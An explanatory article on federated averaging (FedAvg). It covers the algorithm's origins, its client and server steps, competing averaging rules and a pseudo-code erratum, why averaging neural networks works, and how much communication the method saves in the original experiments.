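# Federated averaging (FedAvg): how it works, and why security and unlearning studies compare against it

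## What problem was federated averaging designed to solve?

Federated averaging, or FedAvg, trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many devices or organisations that hold it. A server sends the current model to some of these data holders, called clients. Each client trains the model for a while on its own data and returns the result, and the server averages the returned models and begins another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017), which first circulated in 2016. They also coined the name "federated learning" for the wider approach, because a loose federation of devices does the learning while one server coordinates it.

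### Training as minimisation

A model here is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. Write $w$ for the whole list. One small network in the FedAvg paper, which reads handwritten digits, has 1,663,370 of them. The loss $f_i(w)$ measures how badly the model does on example $i$ when its parameters are $w$; in linear regression, for instance, it is half the squared gap between the predicted and the true value. Training is the search for a $w$ that makes the average loss over all $n$ examples small:

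$$\min_{w} f(w), \qquad f(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(w).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(w)$ lists the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter rises. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla f(w)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each step needs a pass over the entire dataset. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from one randomly chosen example or a small random batch. The estimate is noisy but correct on average, and the computation per step doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. Konečný, McMahan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Federated Optimization* that SGD can in extreme cases reach a useful accuracy in a single pass over the data, in which gradient descent makes only one update.

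SGD needs many steps, each starting from the result of the one before. McMahan and colleagues cite a run on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, that took 50,000 steps on batches of 60 images. That many steps is manageable in a data centre.

### Data on phones

McMahan and colleagues designed federated averaging with phones in mind. A keyboard app that predicts the next word would learn best from what people actually type, and a photo app from the pictures they take and then share or delete. Public datasets are poor substitutes, since Wikipedia, for example, does not read like chat messages. The phone data also doesn't need to be labeled by hand, because the next word typed is itself the right answer. But what people type includes passwords and private messages, which is a good reason not to copy it all to a company's servers.

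Training on the phones themselves removes the need for a central copy of the data, but four properties make the optimisation difficult. Each phone reflects one person's habits, so no phone holds a representative sample. Heavy users have far more data on their phones than light users. There are many more phones than there are examples on a typical phone. Phones are also often offline, or on slow or expensive connections.

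*Federated Optimization* (Konečný, McMahan and Ramage, 2015), an earlier paper by some of the same people, built a test problem from the public posts of 10,000 authors on a social network, treating each author as a client. The task was to predict whether a post would get a comment. The 2,166,693 training examples averaged about 216 per client, but the number each client held ranged from 75 to 9,000.

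### Why communication was the scarce resource

The 2016 paper by Konečný and colleagues sets out the cost in one line. If an algorithm needs $\mathcal{I}$ iterations to reach the accuracy you want, each iteration takes $\mathcal{T}$ seconds of computation, and each requires one exchange over the network costing $c$ seconds, then

$$\text{time} = \mathcal{I} \times (c + \mathcal{T}).$$

SGD needs a very large number of iterations $\mathcal{I}$, each with a very short computation time $\mathcal{T}$. This works well when the communication time per iteration, $c$, is close to zero, but it is very slow when $c$ is much larger than $\mathcal{T}$, because nearly all the time is then spent on communication.

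On phones, $c$ is large. McMahan and colleagues expected upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less. At four bytes per parameter, even the tiny digit network above is about 6.7 MB, which takes around seven seconds to upload at 1 MB/s. Waiting for phones to become available takes longer. They take part only when they are charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and Konečný and colleagues thought there might be only one round of communication a day. At that pace, the 50,000 steps of the MNIST run would take 137 years.

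One round a day turned out to be too pessimistic an estimate for the system as a whole, because the server can use different phones in each round. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a large survey of the field, gives 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days as typical of phone deployments. Even at 1,000 rounds a day, 50,000 steps would take fifty days if each round produced one step.

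Computation, by contrast, was a negligible constraint, because any one phone holds little data and a modern phone's processor gets through it quickly. McMahan and colleagues make this claim for "many model types", and it gets weaker as models grow. It therefore made sense to do more computation in each round so that training needed fewer rounds. McMahan and colleagues tried both using more phones in parallel and having each phone do more work before it reports back. Most of the reduction in rounds came from the extra work on each phone, which is the central idea of FedAvg.

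### The objective

Suppose there are $K$ clients. McMahan and colleagues rewrite the average loss client by client:

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w).$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples on client $k$ and $n$ is the total over all clients, so $n_k/n$ is the client's share of the data. $F_k(w)$ is the average loss of the model $w$ on client $k$'s examples, which is the sum of the losses divided by $n_k$. When the weighted sum is multiplied out, the $n_k$ cancel and the result is the original $f(w)$. The objective is therefore the same as if a company had pooled all the data in one place, but each client can see only the terms for its own examples.

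Counting every example equally is a choice, and it gives more weight to clients with more examples. In the social-network data, the author with 9,000 examples gets 120 times the weight of the author with 75. Avent and colleagues doubt that this is clearly right when clients differ, and mention limiting how much any one user can contribute. Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021), in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, write the weights as a general $p_k$, with $n_k/n$ as one possible setting.

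### IID and non-IID clients

Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each client's examples look like a random draw from the pooled data. In that case the expected value of $F_k(w)$ is $f(w)$, so a client that improves the model on its own data also improves it for everyone, on average. Otherwise the data are non-IID, and $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of $f$. For example, if a client's images are all sevens, a model that always predicts "seven" makes no errors on that client's data but misclassifies every other digit.

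Avent and colleagues categorize the ways real clients can differ, several of which can occur at once. The mix of labels may vary, since pictures of kangaroos come mostly from Australia. The inputs may also vary, as when people write the same words with a different slant. Examples with the same label can look different from place to place, since parked cars have snow on them only in some regions. People may also label the same input differently, as when they finish the same sentence in different ways. Clients also hold different amounts of data. And because phones tend to charge at night, the server draws its clients from different longitudes at different hours, so the mix of clients shifts during training.

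Researchers rarely have data from real phones, so they take a public dataset and split it among pretend clients. Two recipes dominate.

In the older method, McMahan and colleagues sorted the 60,000 MNIST training images by digit, cut the sorted list into 200 shards of 300 images, and gave each of 100 clients two shards. Most clients then held images of only two digits. They called this split "pathological" and meant it as a stress test. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, thought such splits somewhat unrealistic and wanted to be able to adjust how much the clients' data differed.

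They control how much the clients' data differ by using the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions that add up to one. For each client, they draw proportions for the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and give the client 500 images in those proportions. A concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how much the proportions vary between clients. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, all clients approach the same mix, and as it shrinks towards zero, each client ends up with a single class. They credit an earlier paper by Yurochkin and colleagues with using the distribution with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5.

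Hsu and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution to draw a mix of labels for each client, and they give every client 500 examples. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) instead draws, for each label, the proportions in which clients share that label's examples, so clients end up with different numbers of examples. The same $\alpha$ therefore describes different populations under the two methods, and "non-IID with $\alpha = 0.1$" is hard to interpret without knowing which one the experimenters used.

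Both recipes mainly vary the mix of labels, which is only one of the differences that Avent and colleagues list. The usual setup also has 100 clients holding 600 MNIST images each, so there are fewer clients than examples per client, the reverse of the phone setting. Some datasets have natural divisions that avoid some of these problems. McMahan and colleagues also split Shakespeare's plays by speaking role, which gave 1,146 clients of very uneven size. For their largest experiment, they grouped 10 million social-network posts by author, which gave more than 500,000 clients with about 20 posts each.

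### Phones and hospitals

Interest soon spread from phones to organisations that cannot share records, such as hospitals and banks. Avent and colleagues named the two situations cross-device and cross-silo learning. The typical contrasts, from their survey and from Wang and colleagues, are these:

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Phones and other personal devices | Organisations, or one company's separate data centres |
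| Number of clients | Up to $10^{10}$ | Usually 2 to 100 |
| Availability | Only a fraction at any time; 5% or more of those taking part drop out of a round | Almost always available |
| Participation | Probably one round per client in a whole training run | Most or all rounds |
| Memory between rounds | None | Clients can keep some |
| Main bottleneck | Often communication | Communication or computation |

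Google's Gboard keyboard is the standard cross-device example, and Apple has used the approach for its QuickType keyboard and its "Hey Siri" detector. As cross-silo examples, Wang and colleagues list drug discovery by a consortium of pharmaceutical partners and money-laundering detection at the Chinese bank WeBank. The argument that slow uploads justify FedAvg applies fully only to phones. Ten hospitals with good network links could communicate far more often, so a cross-silo study that uses FedAvg needs another reason to use it.

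### What existed before

Averaging separately trained models was not new in 2016. The most economical version communicates once: every machine trains to completion on its own data, and a single average of the results is the final model. Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*, worked out when this one-shot averaging succeeds. With $N$ examples spread at random over $m$ machines, and under some smoothness conditions, the mean squared error of the averaged parameters shrinks like

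$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{(N/m)^2}.$$

The $1/N$ term is the best that anyone could do with all the data in one place. The other term depends on how much data each machine has, and it is smaller than the $1/N$ term as long as there are fewer machines than examples per machine. Phones are far from meeting that condition. For the social-network data, with 10,000 clients and 216 examples each, the second term is about 46 times the first (ignoring constants), even assuming the data are IID.

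Shamir, Srebro and Zhang (2013), in *Communication Efficient Distributed Optimization using an Approximate Newton-type Method*, found a more severe limit. They constructed a one-dimensional problem, with a loss that curves only weakly around its minimum, on which the one-shot average does no better than a single machine using only its own data. The machines' answers are all biased in the same direction, so averaging them does not remove the bias, however many machines take part.

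The obvious remedy is to average repeatedly, as McDonald, Hall and Mann (2010) did in *Distributed Training Strategies for the Structured Perceptron*. A perceptron is a simple classifier that changes its weights only when it makes a mistake. They first gave four examples, split over two machines, that one perceptron can classify perfectly but that no weighted average of the two separately trained perceptrons can. They then had each machine train for one pass over its share of the data, averaged the weights, sent the average back out and repeated. This is already FedAvg in outline. With ten shards, the method scored 87.9 on the F-measure (a combined score for precision and recall) at finding names in text, against 85.8 for an ordinary perceptron trained on all the data in sequence. They noted that the repeated exchanges use more of the network, but judged this a lesser issue on well-connected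 clusters.

Povey, Zhang and Khudanpur (2014) later applied parameter averaging to neural networks in *Parallel training of DNNs with Natural Gradient and Parameter Averaging*. They trained speech-recognition networks on several machines and averaged the parameters every minute or two, typically after each machine had processed 400,000 samples. The method worked well only with their modified form of SGD, and the speedup stayed proportional to the number of graphics processors only up to about four or eight. Each machine held a random subset of the data, so in today's terms the clients were IID.

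Nobody had a method for training deep networks on phone-like data. In their 2015 experiment, Konečný and colleagues found that two existing communication-efficient algorithms diverged, and that another, CoCoA, converged more slowly than plain gradient descent. Their own algorithm did well, but they had tested it only on logistic regression and listed deep learning as future work.

### What the FedAvg paper claimed as new

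McMahan and colleagues claimed three contributions: identifying training on decentralised phone data as an important research problem, selecting "a straightforward and practical algorithm" for it, and testing that algorithm extensively. They say they adapted the algorithm from the style used in earlier perceptron and speech work, and the problem had largely appeared in the 2015 paper, which two of them co-wrote. Their claim therefore rests mainly on the experiments. They trained over 2,000 models in the initial study alone, and reported needing 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than synchronised SGD.

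"Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data", the paper that introduced FedAvg, uses a fixed set of clients with fixed data in its experiments. It explicitly leaves several practical problems out of scope, including phones whose availability depends on the data they hold, and clients that never respond or send back corrupted updates.

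## How does federated averaging work, step by step?

FedAvg extends a simpler algorithm, FedSGD, which McMahan and colleagues used as their baseline. In each round of FedSGD, the server picks a random fraction $C$ of the clients and sends them the global model $w_t$. Each of those clients computes a single gradient over all of its examples, $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$, and sends it back. The server averages the gradients in proportion to the clients' data and takes one step. When every client takes part ($C = 1$), that step is

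$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k .$$

The weighted sum equals $\nabla f(w_t)$, so this is ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data, except that the data stays on the clients. McMahan and colleagues preferred this to having one random client process one small batch per round, because phones work in parallel and including more of them in a round adds little waiting time.

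### From averaging gradients to averaging models

Suppose each client takes the step itself. Client $k$ computes $w_{t+1}^k = w_t - \eta g_k$ and returns this model instead of its gradient, and the server averages the models:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,(w_t - \eta g_k) = w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k .$$

This equals the FedSGD step because every client starts from the same $w_t$ and uses the same learning rate, and the weights $n_k/n$ add up to one.

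Once clients return models, they don't have to stop after one step. A client that takes two steps returns

$$w_{t+1}^k = w_t - \eta \nabla F_k(w_t) - \eta \nabla F_k\big(w_t - \eta \nabla F_k(w_t)\big).$$

FedAvg extends FedSGD by having each client take extra local steps before uploading its model. Client $k$ therefore computes its second gradient at a point that no other client has reached. The Vector Institute's *The FedOpt Family of Aggregation Strategies* points out that the average of the resulting models is in general no longer a gradient step on the pooled data. The extra steps also pull each client towards its own optimum (client drift), but they fit more training into each round for the same upload.

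Researchers in data-centre computing study almost the same procedure under the name local SGD. According to Wang and colleagues, FedAvg differs in that only some clients take part in each round. Researchers analysing local SGD also often assume that all machines draw data from the same distribution and take the same number of steps.

### The algorithm and its three controls

In plain notation, with $K$ clients in total and a learning rate $\eta$, the algorithm is:

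```
SERVER
  choose starting parameters w
  in each round:
      m = max(C × K, 1)
      S = m clients, drawn at random
      send w to every client in S
      each client k in S, in parallel:  w_k = CLIENT(k, w)
      M = sum of n_k over the clients in S
      w = sum over the clients in S of (n_k / M) × w_k

CLIENT(k, w)
  split the client's n_k examples into batches of size B
  repeat E times:
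      for each batch b:
          w = w − η × (gradient of the loss on b, at w)
  return w
```

$C$ is the fraction of clients that train in each round. The `max` guarantees at least one, so "$C = 0$" in McMahan and colleagues' experiments means one client per round. $E$ is the number of passes, or epochs, that each client makes over its own data, and $B$ is the batch size. Setting $B = \infty$ makes the client treat all its data as one batch, and also setting $E = 1$ gives FedSGD.

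The number of local steps that client $k$ takes in a round is

$$u_k = E\,\frac{n_k}{B}.$$

An MNIST client with 600 images takes 12 steps when $E = 1$ and $B = 50$, and 1,200 when $E = 20$ and $B = 10$. Both $E = 5, B = 50$ and $E = 1, B = 10$ give 60 steps, but the first makes the phone process every image five times and the second only once. McMahan and colleagues therefore recommend lowering $B$ first. As long as the batches are still big enough to keep the phone's hardware busy, the extra steps add essentially no computing time.

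Since $u_k$ grows with $n_k$, a client with more data gets a larger weight in the average and also moves further from $w_t$ during the round. If the learning rate is small enough that gradients barely change during the round, the client's model moves by roughly $-\eta u_k \nabla F_k(w_t)$, so its effect on the average grows with $n_k^2$. A client with 600 examples then has about 36 times the effect of one with 100, although the objective gives it only 6 times the weight. FedSGD doesn't have this problem because every client takes one step.

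Theoretical papers often give every client the same number of local steps. They also use the same letters with different meanings. In *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019), $E$ counts gradient steps instead of passes over the data, so $E = 5$ means five steps. For the MNIST client above, with $B = 10$, $E = 5$ would mean five passes, or 300 steps.

### One round with numbers

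Take a single parameter whose value in the global model is 1.00. Three clients train and return their own versions of it:

| Client | Examples | Weight | Returned value | Change from 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.6 | 1.20 | +0.20 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| C | 100 | 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The new global value is $0.6 \times 1.20 + 0.3 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.72 + 0.27 + 0.05 = 1.04$. The server averages every other parameter separately in the same way, using the same weights.

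The weights matter here because a plain average of the three values is about 0.87, which would have moved the parameter down instead of up. Many publications use the plain average and still call the algorithm FedAvg. The textbook *Federated Learning* (2025) gives pseudo-code that divides by the number of selected clients, and *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition* (2026) has the server take a plain average of the models it receives. The two averages are the same when all clients hold equal amounts of data, as in the usual MNIST setup. Otherwise the plain average optimises a different objective, in which every client counts equally regardless of how much data it has.

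Weighting by examples also requires the server to trust the count $n_k$ that each client reports, and a dishonest client can exploit this by reporting a false one.

### When only some clients report

For years the published pseudo-code contained a mistake at this step. In earlier versions of the paper, the server weights each client's model by that client's share of the whole dataset, $n_k/n$, and adds up all $K$ models, although only the selected clients have trained and returned one. If client A is absent from the round above and the server adds up only B's and C's models, the formula gives $0.27 + 0.05 = 0.32$. The weights add up to only 0.4, so the parameter shrinks towards zero for a reason unrelated to the data. There are two sensible ways to fix this, and they give different results.

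The server can renormalise by dividing by the 400 examples held by the clients that did report, which gives $(300 \times 0.90 + 100 \times 0.50)/400 = 0.80$. Or it can count the absent client, A, as unchanged, so that A contributes the old value with its full weight, which gives $0.6 \times 1.00 + 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.92$.

In the 2023 revision of the paper, the pseudo-code sums over the reporting clients only and divides by their total number of examples, so the answer is 0.80. A footnote marked "Erratum" corrects earlier versions, which wrongly summed over all $K$ clients. But the old formula had been in circulation for years by then. Li and colleagues, who compared several averaging rules in 2019, listed the original FedAvg as the rule that keeps absent clients at the old global model, which gives 0.92.

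They analysed a different rule themselves, in which the server multiplies the weighted models by $K/m$ when $m$ of $K$ clients report. The weights then add up to one only on average over many rounds. In this round, with two of three clients reporting, the result is $1.5 \times 0.32 = 0.48$, lower than either client's own value. Their convergence proof for this rule assumes that all clients hold equal amounts of data, which makes the weights add up to exactly one. To cover clients with unequal amounts of data, they rescale each client's loss.

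Applying the same factor to the changes instead of the models avoids the odd result and gives $1.00 + 1.5 \times (-0.03 - 0.05) = 0.88$. *Adaptive Federated Optimization Across Smooth and Nonsmooth Regimes* (2026) uses a general form of this correction, dividing each reporting client's contribution by its probability of taking part. The paper shows that this removes the bias from unequal participation.

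We can check each rule for bias by averaging its results over the three pairs of clients that could have reported and comparing that average with 1.04, the result when every client reports.

| Rule | Result when B and C report | Average over the three possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Renormalise (the corrected FedAvg) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Count absent clients as unchanged | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| Scale the models by $K/m$ | 0.48 | 1.04 |
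| Scale the changes by $K/m$ | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Plain average of those reporting | 0.70 | 0.87 |

The corrected rule is slightly biased. Client A holds 60% of the data, but its average weight over the three pairs is only about 51%, because its weight drops to zero when it is absent and can't rise above one when it is present. McMahan and colleagues remark that the FedSGD gradient is right on average. With renormalised weights, this holds exactly if clients hold equal amounts of data and only approximately otherwise. The bias is usually smaller than in this three-client example, because when hundreds of clients report, the number of examples per round varies much less in proportion.

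Renormalising has a practical advantage that probably outweighs the bias, because the server needs only the models and example counts it receives. Counting absent clients as unchanged requires the total number of examples, and scaling by $K/m$ requires the total number of clients. As Wang and colleagues point out, a server that trains on phones knows neither in advance. They renormalise in their own statement of FedAvg, and Google's phone system did so well before the erratum. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes that system. To allow for dropouts, the server selects 30% more clients than it needs, waits until enough have reported, and divides the sum of their weighted updates by the sum of their weights. In one sample of training sessions, 75% ended with an accepted upload, 22% finished too late for the server to accept the result, and 2% broke off before finishing. The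 system weights updates by the number of batches on each phone instead of the number of examples, which is nearly equivalent except on phones with very little data.

All the averages in the table assume that every pair is equally likely. In practice, some phones participate far more often than others, which makes the choice of averaging rule matter more. *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025) tested this on MNIST and a synthetic regression problem, selecting ten clients per round with probabilities that decreased exponentially along the list of clients. A plain average over the clients that reported consistently beat the weighted version of FedAvg, even though the latter had access to the selection probabilities, and the gap grew as participation became more skewed.

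### FedAvg as a step taken by the server

Google's phones send back the difference between their trained model and the one they received, because differences compress better than whole models. The server knows $w_t$, so it loses nothing. Write $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ for this client update and $p_k$ for the client's weight among those reporting. The weights add up to one, so

$$\sum_{k} p_k\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_{k} p_k\, \Delta_k = w_t + \Delta .$$

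In the example with all three clients, $\Delta = 0.12 - 0.03 - 0.05 = 0.04$, and the new value is again 1.04.

Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, noticed what this form allows. The server can treat $-\Delta$ as if it were a gradient and hand it to any optimiser, with a server learning rate $\eta_s$. They named the resulting family FedOpt. If the server's optimiser is plain SGD, the update is

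$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_s(-\Delta) = w_t + \eta_s \Delta ,$$

and at $\eta_s = 1$ this is model averaging. FedAvg is therefore the member of the family that uses SGD on the clients and SGD with a learning rate of 1 on the server. At $\eta_s = 0.5$ the parameter in the example would move only to 1.02, and at $\eta_s = 1.5$ it would overshoot the average and land on 1.06. Reddi and colleagues call $-\Delta$ a pseudo-gradient, since after several local steps it is in general not the gradient of the shared loss. *FDA-Opt* (2025) gives the reason for putting the more elaborate optimisers, such as adaptive ones, on the server: each client has too little data to estimate the statistics these optimisers rely on, and usually keeps nothing between rounds.

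The two readings of the old pseudo-code differ only in the server learning rate. Counting absent clients as unchanged is the same as renormalising over the clients that reported and then using a server learning rate equal to their share of all examples. With B and C present, the renormalised change is $-0.20$ and the share is 0.4, so the parameter moves by $-0.08$ to 0.92. Anyone who counted absent clients as unchanged was therefore running FedAvg with a smaller server step that varied from round to round.

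*On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) obtains FedSGD as another member of this family by having every client take one full-batch step with a client learning rate of 1. Each client's update is then the negative of its gradient, and $\eta_s$ sets the step size, as $\eta$ did before. Only the product $\eta\,\eta_s$ matters when clients take a single local step, but the two rates have different effects over several steps because $\eta$ also determines where each client computes its later gradients.

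Reddi and colleagues tuned the server learning rate of the algorithm they call "FedAvg" in their experiments, and they state that it is strictly more general than the original, which fixes the rate at 1. A rate of 1 doesn't necessarily minimise their theoretical bound on the error. A paper that reports beating "FedAvg" may have beaten the fixed version or the tuned one, which is harder to beat.

### Why averaging neural networks works at all

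Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, which are shaped like a single bowl. When the loss is convex, the loss of an averaged model is never higher than the average of the individual models' losses. Neural network losses aren't convex, and averaging two good networks can produce a useless one.

A tiny network shows how averaging can fail. It has one input $x$ and two hidden neurons, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The neuron that handles positive inputs has input and output weights of 1, and the one that handles negative inputs has input and output weights of −1, so the network outputs exactly $x$. Swapping the neurons changes the order of the parameters but not the output. If we average the original and swapped parameter lists, every weight becomes $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$, and the averaged network outputs zero for any input. A layer of 200 neurons has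 $200!$ such orderings, and nothing makes two networks that start from different random numbers settle on the same one.

McMahan and colleagues tested parameter averaging on a small digit-recognition network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each and 199,210 parameters in total. They trained two copies on separate random samples of 600 MNIST images. Each copy took 240 SGD steps on batches of 50, which is 20 passes over its sample and about when such a model begins to overfit. They then mixed the two sets of parameters as $\theta w + (1-\theta)w'$ for 50 values of $\theta$ between −0.2 and 1.2, and measured the loss of each mixture on the full MNIST training set.

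Averaging the two copies gave a bad model when they had started from different random parameters. When they had started from the same ones, the half-and-half average had a significantly lower loss than either copy. The two copies were trained on different samples in both cases, so the starting point explains the different results.

Later researchers gave the bad case a measure, the loss barrier. *BUMP* (2026) states it for two networks $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$ with about the same loss $\mathcal{L}$:

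$$\max_{\lambda \in [0,1]} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_A + \lambda \Theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta_A) + \mathcal{L}(\Theta_B)\big).$$

The barrier between two networks is the highest loss on the straight line between them, minus the average loss at its two ends. If the barrier is zero, mixing the networks does not raise the loss above that average, as *Model Merging* (2026) describes for two models inside one low-loss region. *Communication-Efficient Personalized Adaptation via Federated-Local Model Merging* (2026) cites several studies in which networks trained from the same initialisation could be joined by a straight low-loss path. Much of the barrier seems to come from differences in neuron order. *BUMP* reports that Ainsworth and colleagues (2023) removed the barrier between two networks by reordering the neurons of one to match the other.

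In FedAvg, clients begin each round with matching neurons, without a separate alignment step. Every client starts from a copy of the same $w_t$, so neuron 17 on one phone begins as neuron 17 on all the others. The copies move apart during local training, and the next round returns every client to a common starting point. The longer clients train between averages, the further the copies can move apart and the less reliably their neurons match.

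A zero barrier explains why the averaged model is no worse than the two copies it came from, but in the MNIST test it was clearly better. This is probably because each copy had begun to overfit its own 600 images, and averaging partly cancels the errors specific to each sample. McMahan and colleagues similarly conjecture that averaging in FedAvg acts as a regulariser, much like dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training to limit overfitting. Their MNIST test was fairly easy, though, because the network was small and both copies were learning the same task from random samples of the same data.

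## How much communication does it save?

McMahan and colleagues measured communication by training a model in each setting and counting the rounds it took to first reach a fixed test accuracy. They tuned the learning rate separately for each setting, usually over 11 to 13 values, and the counts leave out the rounds used for tuning. The experiments date from 2016, and the models are tiny by today's standards.

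| Task and target accuracy | Split of the data | FedSGD rounds | FedAvg rounds | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 99% | IID | 626 | 20 | 31× |
| MNIST digits, 99% | Two digits per client | 483 | 173 | 2.8× |
| Next character in Shakespeare, 54% | IID | 2,488 | 192 | 13× |
| Next character in Shakespeare, 54% | By speaking role | 3,906 | 41 | 95× |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 82% | IID | 6,600 | 630 | 10× |
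| Next word in social-network posts, 10.5% | By author | 820 | 35 | 23× |

The digit experiments used a small convolutional network with 1,663,370 parameters, and ten of the 100 clients trained in each round. The 20-round result on IID data came from $E = 5$ and $B = 10$, which is 300 local steps per client. The same setting took 229 rounds on two-digit clients, and increasing the local steps to 1,200 reduced that to 173. Three of the eight FedAvg settings were slower than FedSGD on the two-digit clients, taking 600, 672 and 1,000 rounds against 483.

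Small differences between these counts probably mean little. McMahan and colleagues report 339 rounds for one IID setting ($E = 5$, $B = \infty$, ten clients) in one table and 179 for the same setting in another, and don't explain the gap.

The largest saving came from the Shakespeare data. Splitting the plays by role made FedSGD slower than on IID data but made FedAvg almost five times faster. McMahan and colleagues conjecture that this happened because a few roles have many lines, and those clients benefit most from long local training. The average client took 37 local steps in a round, so a role with ten times as many lines would take about 370.

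The 10.5% accuracy in the next-word experiment is better than it looks, because the model had to pick the right word out of 10,000. The server used 200 clients per round, so 35 rounds involved at most 7,000 of the more than 500,000 clients, or less than 2%. McMahan and colleagues tuned both algorithms less thoroughly here because the runs took a lot of computation.

FedAvg also produced better models. On IID digits, FedSGD reached 99.22% after 1,200 rounds and had not improved by round 6,000, while FedAvg with $E = 20$ and $B = 10$ reached 99.44% after 300 rounds.

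### From rounds to bytes

Each copy of the digit network is about 6.65 MB, so ten clients upload 66.5 MB per round. Uploads total about 41.7 GB over 626 rounds of FedSGD and about 1.3 GB over 20 rounds of FedAvg. Each client trains in a tenth of the rounds on average, so its own uploads fall from roughly 420 MB to 13 MB. When clients hold images of only two digits, the total falls only from 32.1 GB to 11.5 GB. Clients must also download the model before they train, which doubles all of these figures.

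FedAvg needs less communication than FedSGD, but it can need more than uploading the data would. The 60,000 MNIST training images take up 47 MB at one byte per pixel, so the clients could have uploaded all of their data with less traffic than a single round of FedAvg. The gap is larger in the next-word experiment, where no client had more than 5,000 words, perhaps 30 KB of text, and the model was almost 20 MB. In both cases the reason to leave the data on the clients is privacy. Federated training uses less traffic than collecting the data only when clients hold a lot of data relative to the size of the model.

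The number of rounds can also be a misleading measure of traffic. On CIFAR-10, McMahan and colleagues also tested ordinary SGD with batches of 100 images, which took 31,000 steps to reach 82% accuracy. If one client computed each step, that would require 31,000 uploads. FedAvg took 630 rounds with ten clients each, or 6,300 uploads. That is 49 times fewer rounds than SGD but only about five times fewer uploads. FedSGD needed 66,000 uploads, more than twice as many as SGD.

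FedAvg reduced communication by doing more computation. Each of the ten clients went through its 500 images five times per round. Over the whole run, FedAvg processed 15.8 million images, against 3.1 million for SGD. The extra computation is worthwhile on an idle phone, but much less clearly so where computing time is expensive.

### More clients or more local steps?

McMahan and colleagues trained their smaller digit network, which has two layers of 200 neurons, with different numbers of clients per round and local steps per client, and counted the rounds it took to reach 97% accuracy. Each client made one pass over its 600 images, either as a single batch (one step) or in batches of ten (60 steps).

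| Clients per round | IID, 1 step | IID, 60 steps | Two digits, 1 step | Two digits, 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,455 | 316 | 4,278 | 3,275 |
| 10 | 1,474 | 87 | 1,796 | 664 |
| 100 | not reached | 70 | not reached | 380 |

On IID data, going from one client to ten didn't reduce the number of rounds when each client took a single step per round, probably because 600 random images already give a fairly accurate gradient. Averaging ten such gradients makes the step slightly more accurate, but the model still moves only one step per round. Adding local steps alone cut the rounds by a factor of 4.6. Combining local steps with ten clients cut them by a factor of 17, so extra clients do help once there is local training to average. Increasing to 100 clients reduced the rounds only a little further.

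The pattern differs when each client holds examples of only two digits. A single client's gradient is then a poor estimate of the shared loss's gradient. Using ten clients reduced communication by a factor of 2.4 even without local steps, while sixty local steps on one client reduced it by a factor of only 1.3.

Using more clients per round reduces the number of rounds but increases total traffic, whereas taking more local steps reduces both. With 60 local steps on IID data, one client per round reached the target after 316 uploads, ten clients after 870, and 100 clients after 7,000. This supports the claim by McMahan and colleagues that most of the speedup came from local computation, once a minimum number of clients took part. They used a tenth of the clients per round in most of their other experiments.

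### When local training goes on too long

The gains from local steps shrink quickly. For the convolutional network on IID digits, raising the steps per round from 300 to 1,200 reduced the number of rounds from 20 to 18. For the smaller network on two-digit clients, raising the steps from 600 to 1,200 increased the number of rounds from 497 to 738.

This must happen when the loss is convex, because a client that trains for long enough reaches the minimum of its own loss, wherever it started. In the next round it would start from the averaged model and reach the same minimum, so the second average would equal the first. FedAvg then becomes one-shot averaging, with all of its limits, and further rounds are wasted.

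McMahan and colleagues tested very large values of $E$ on neural networks. On Shakespeare, training could stall or diverge, but training the digit network did not slow significantly. On the next-word task, five passes did slightly worse than one. They suggested reducing the local work as training goes on, much as one lowers a learning rate.

### Local steps between data centres

Training large language models involves the same trade between computation and communication. In the standard method, data-parallel training, many chips each compute a gradient on part of a batch and average the gradients before every step. This is close to FedSGD, and it needs very fast links, so companies put the chips in one place. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) proposed splitting the work among groups of chips that communicate rarely, a method they describe as a variant of federated averaging.

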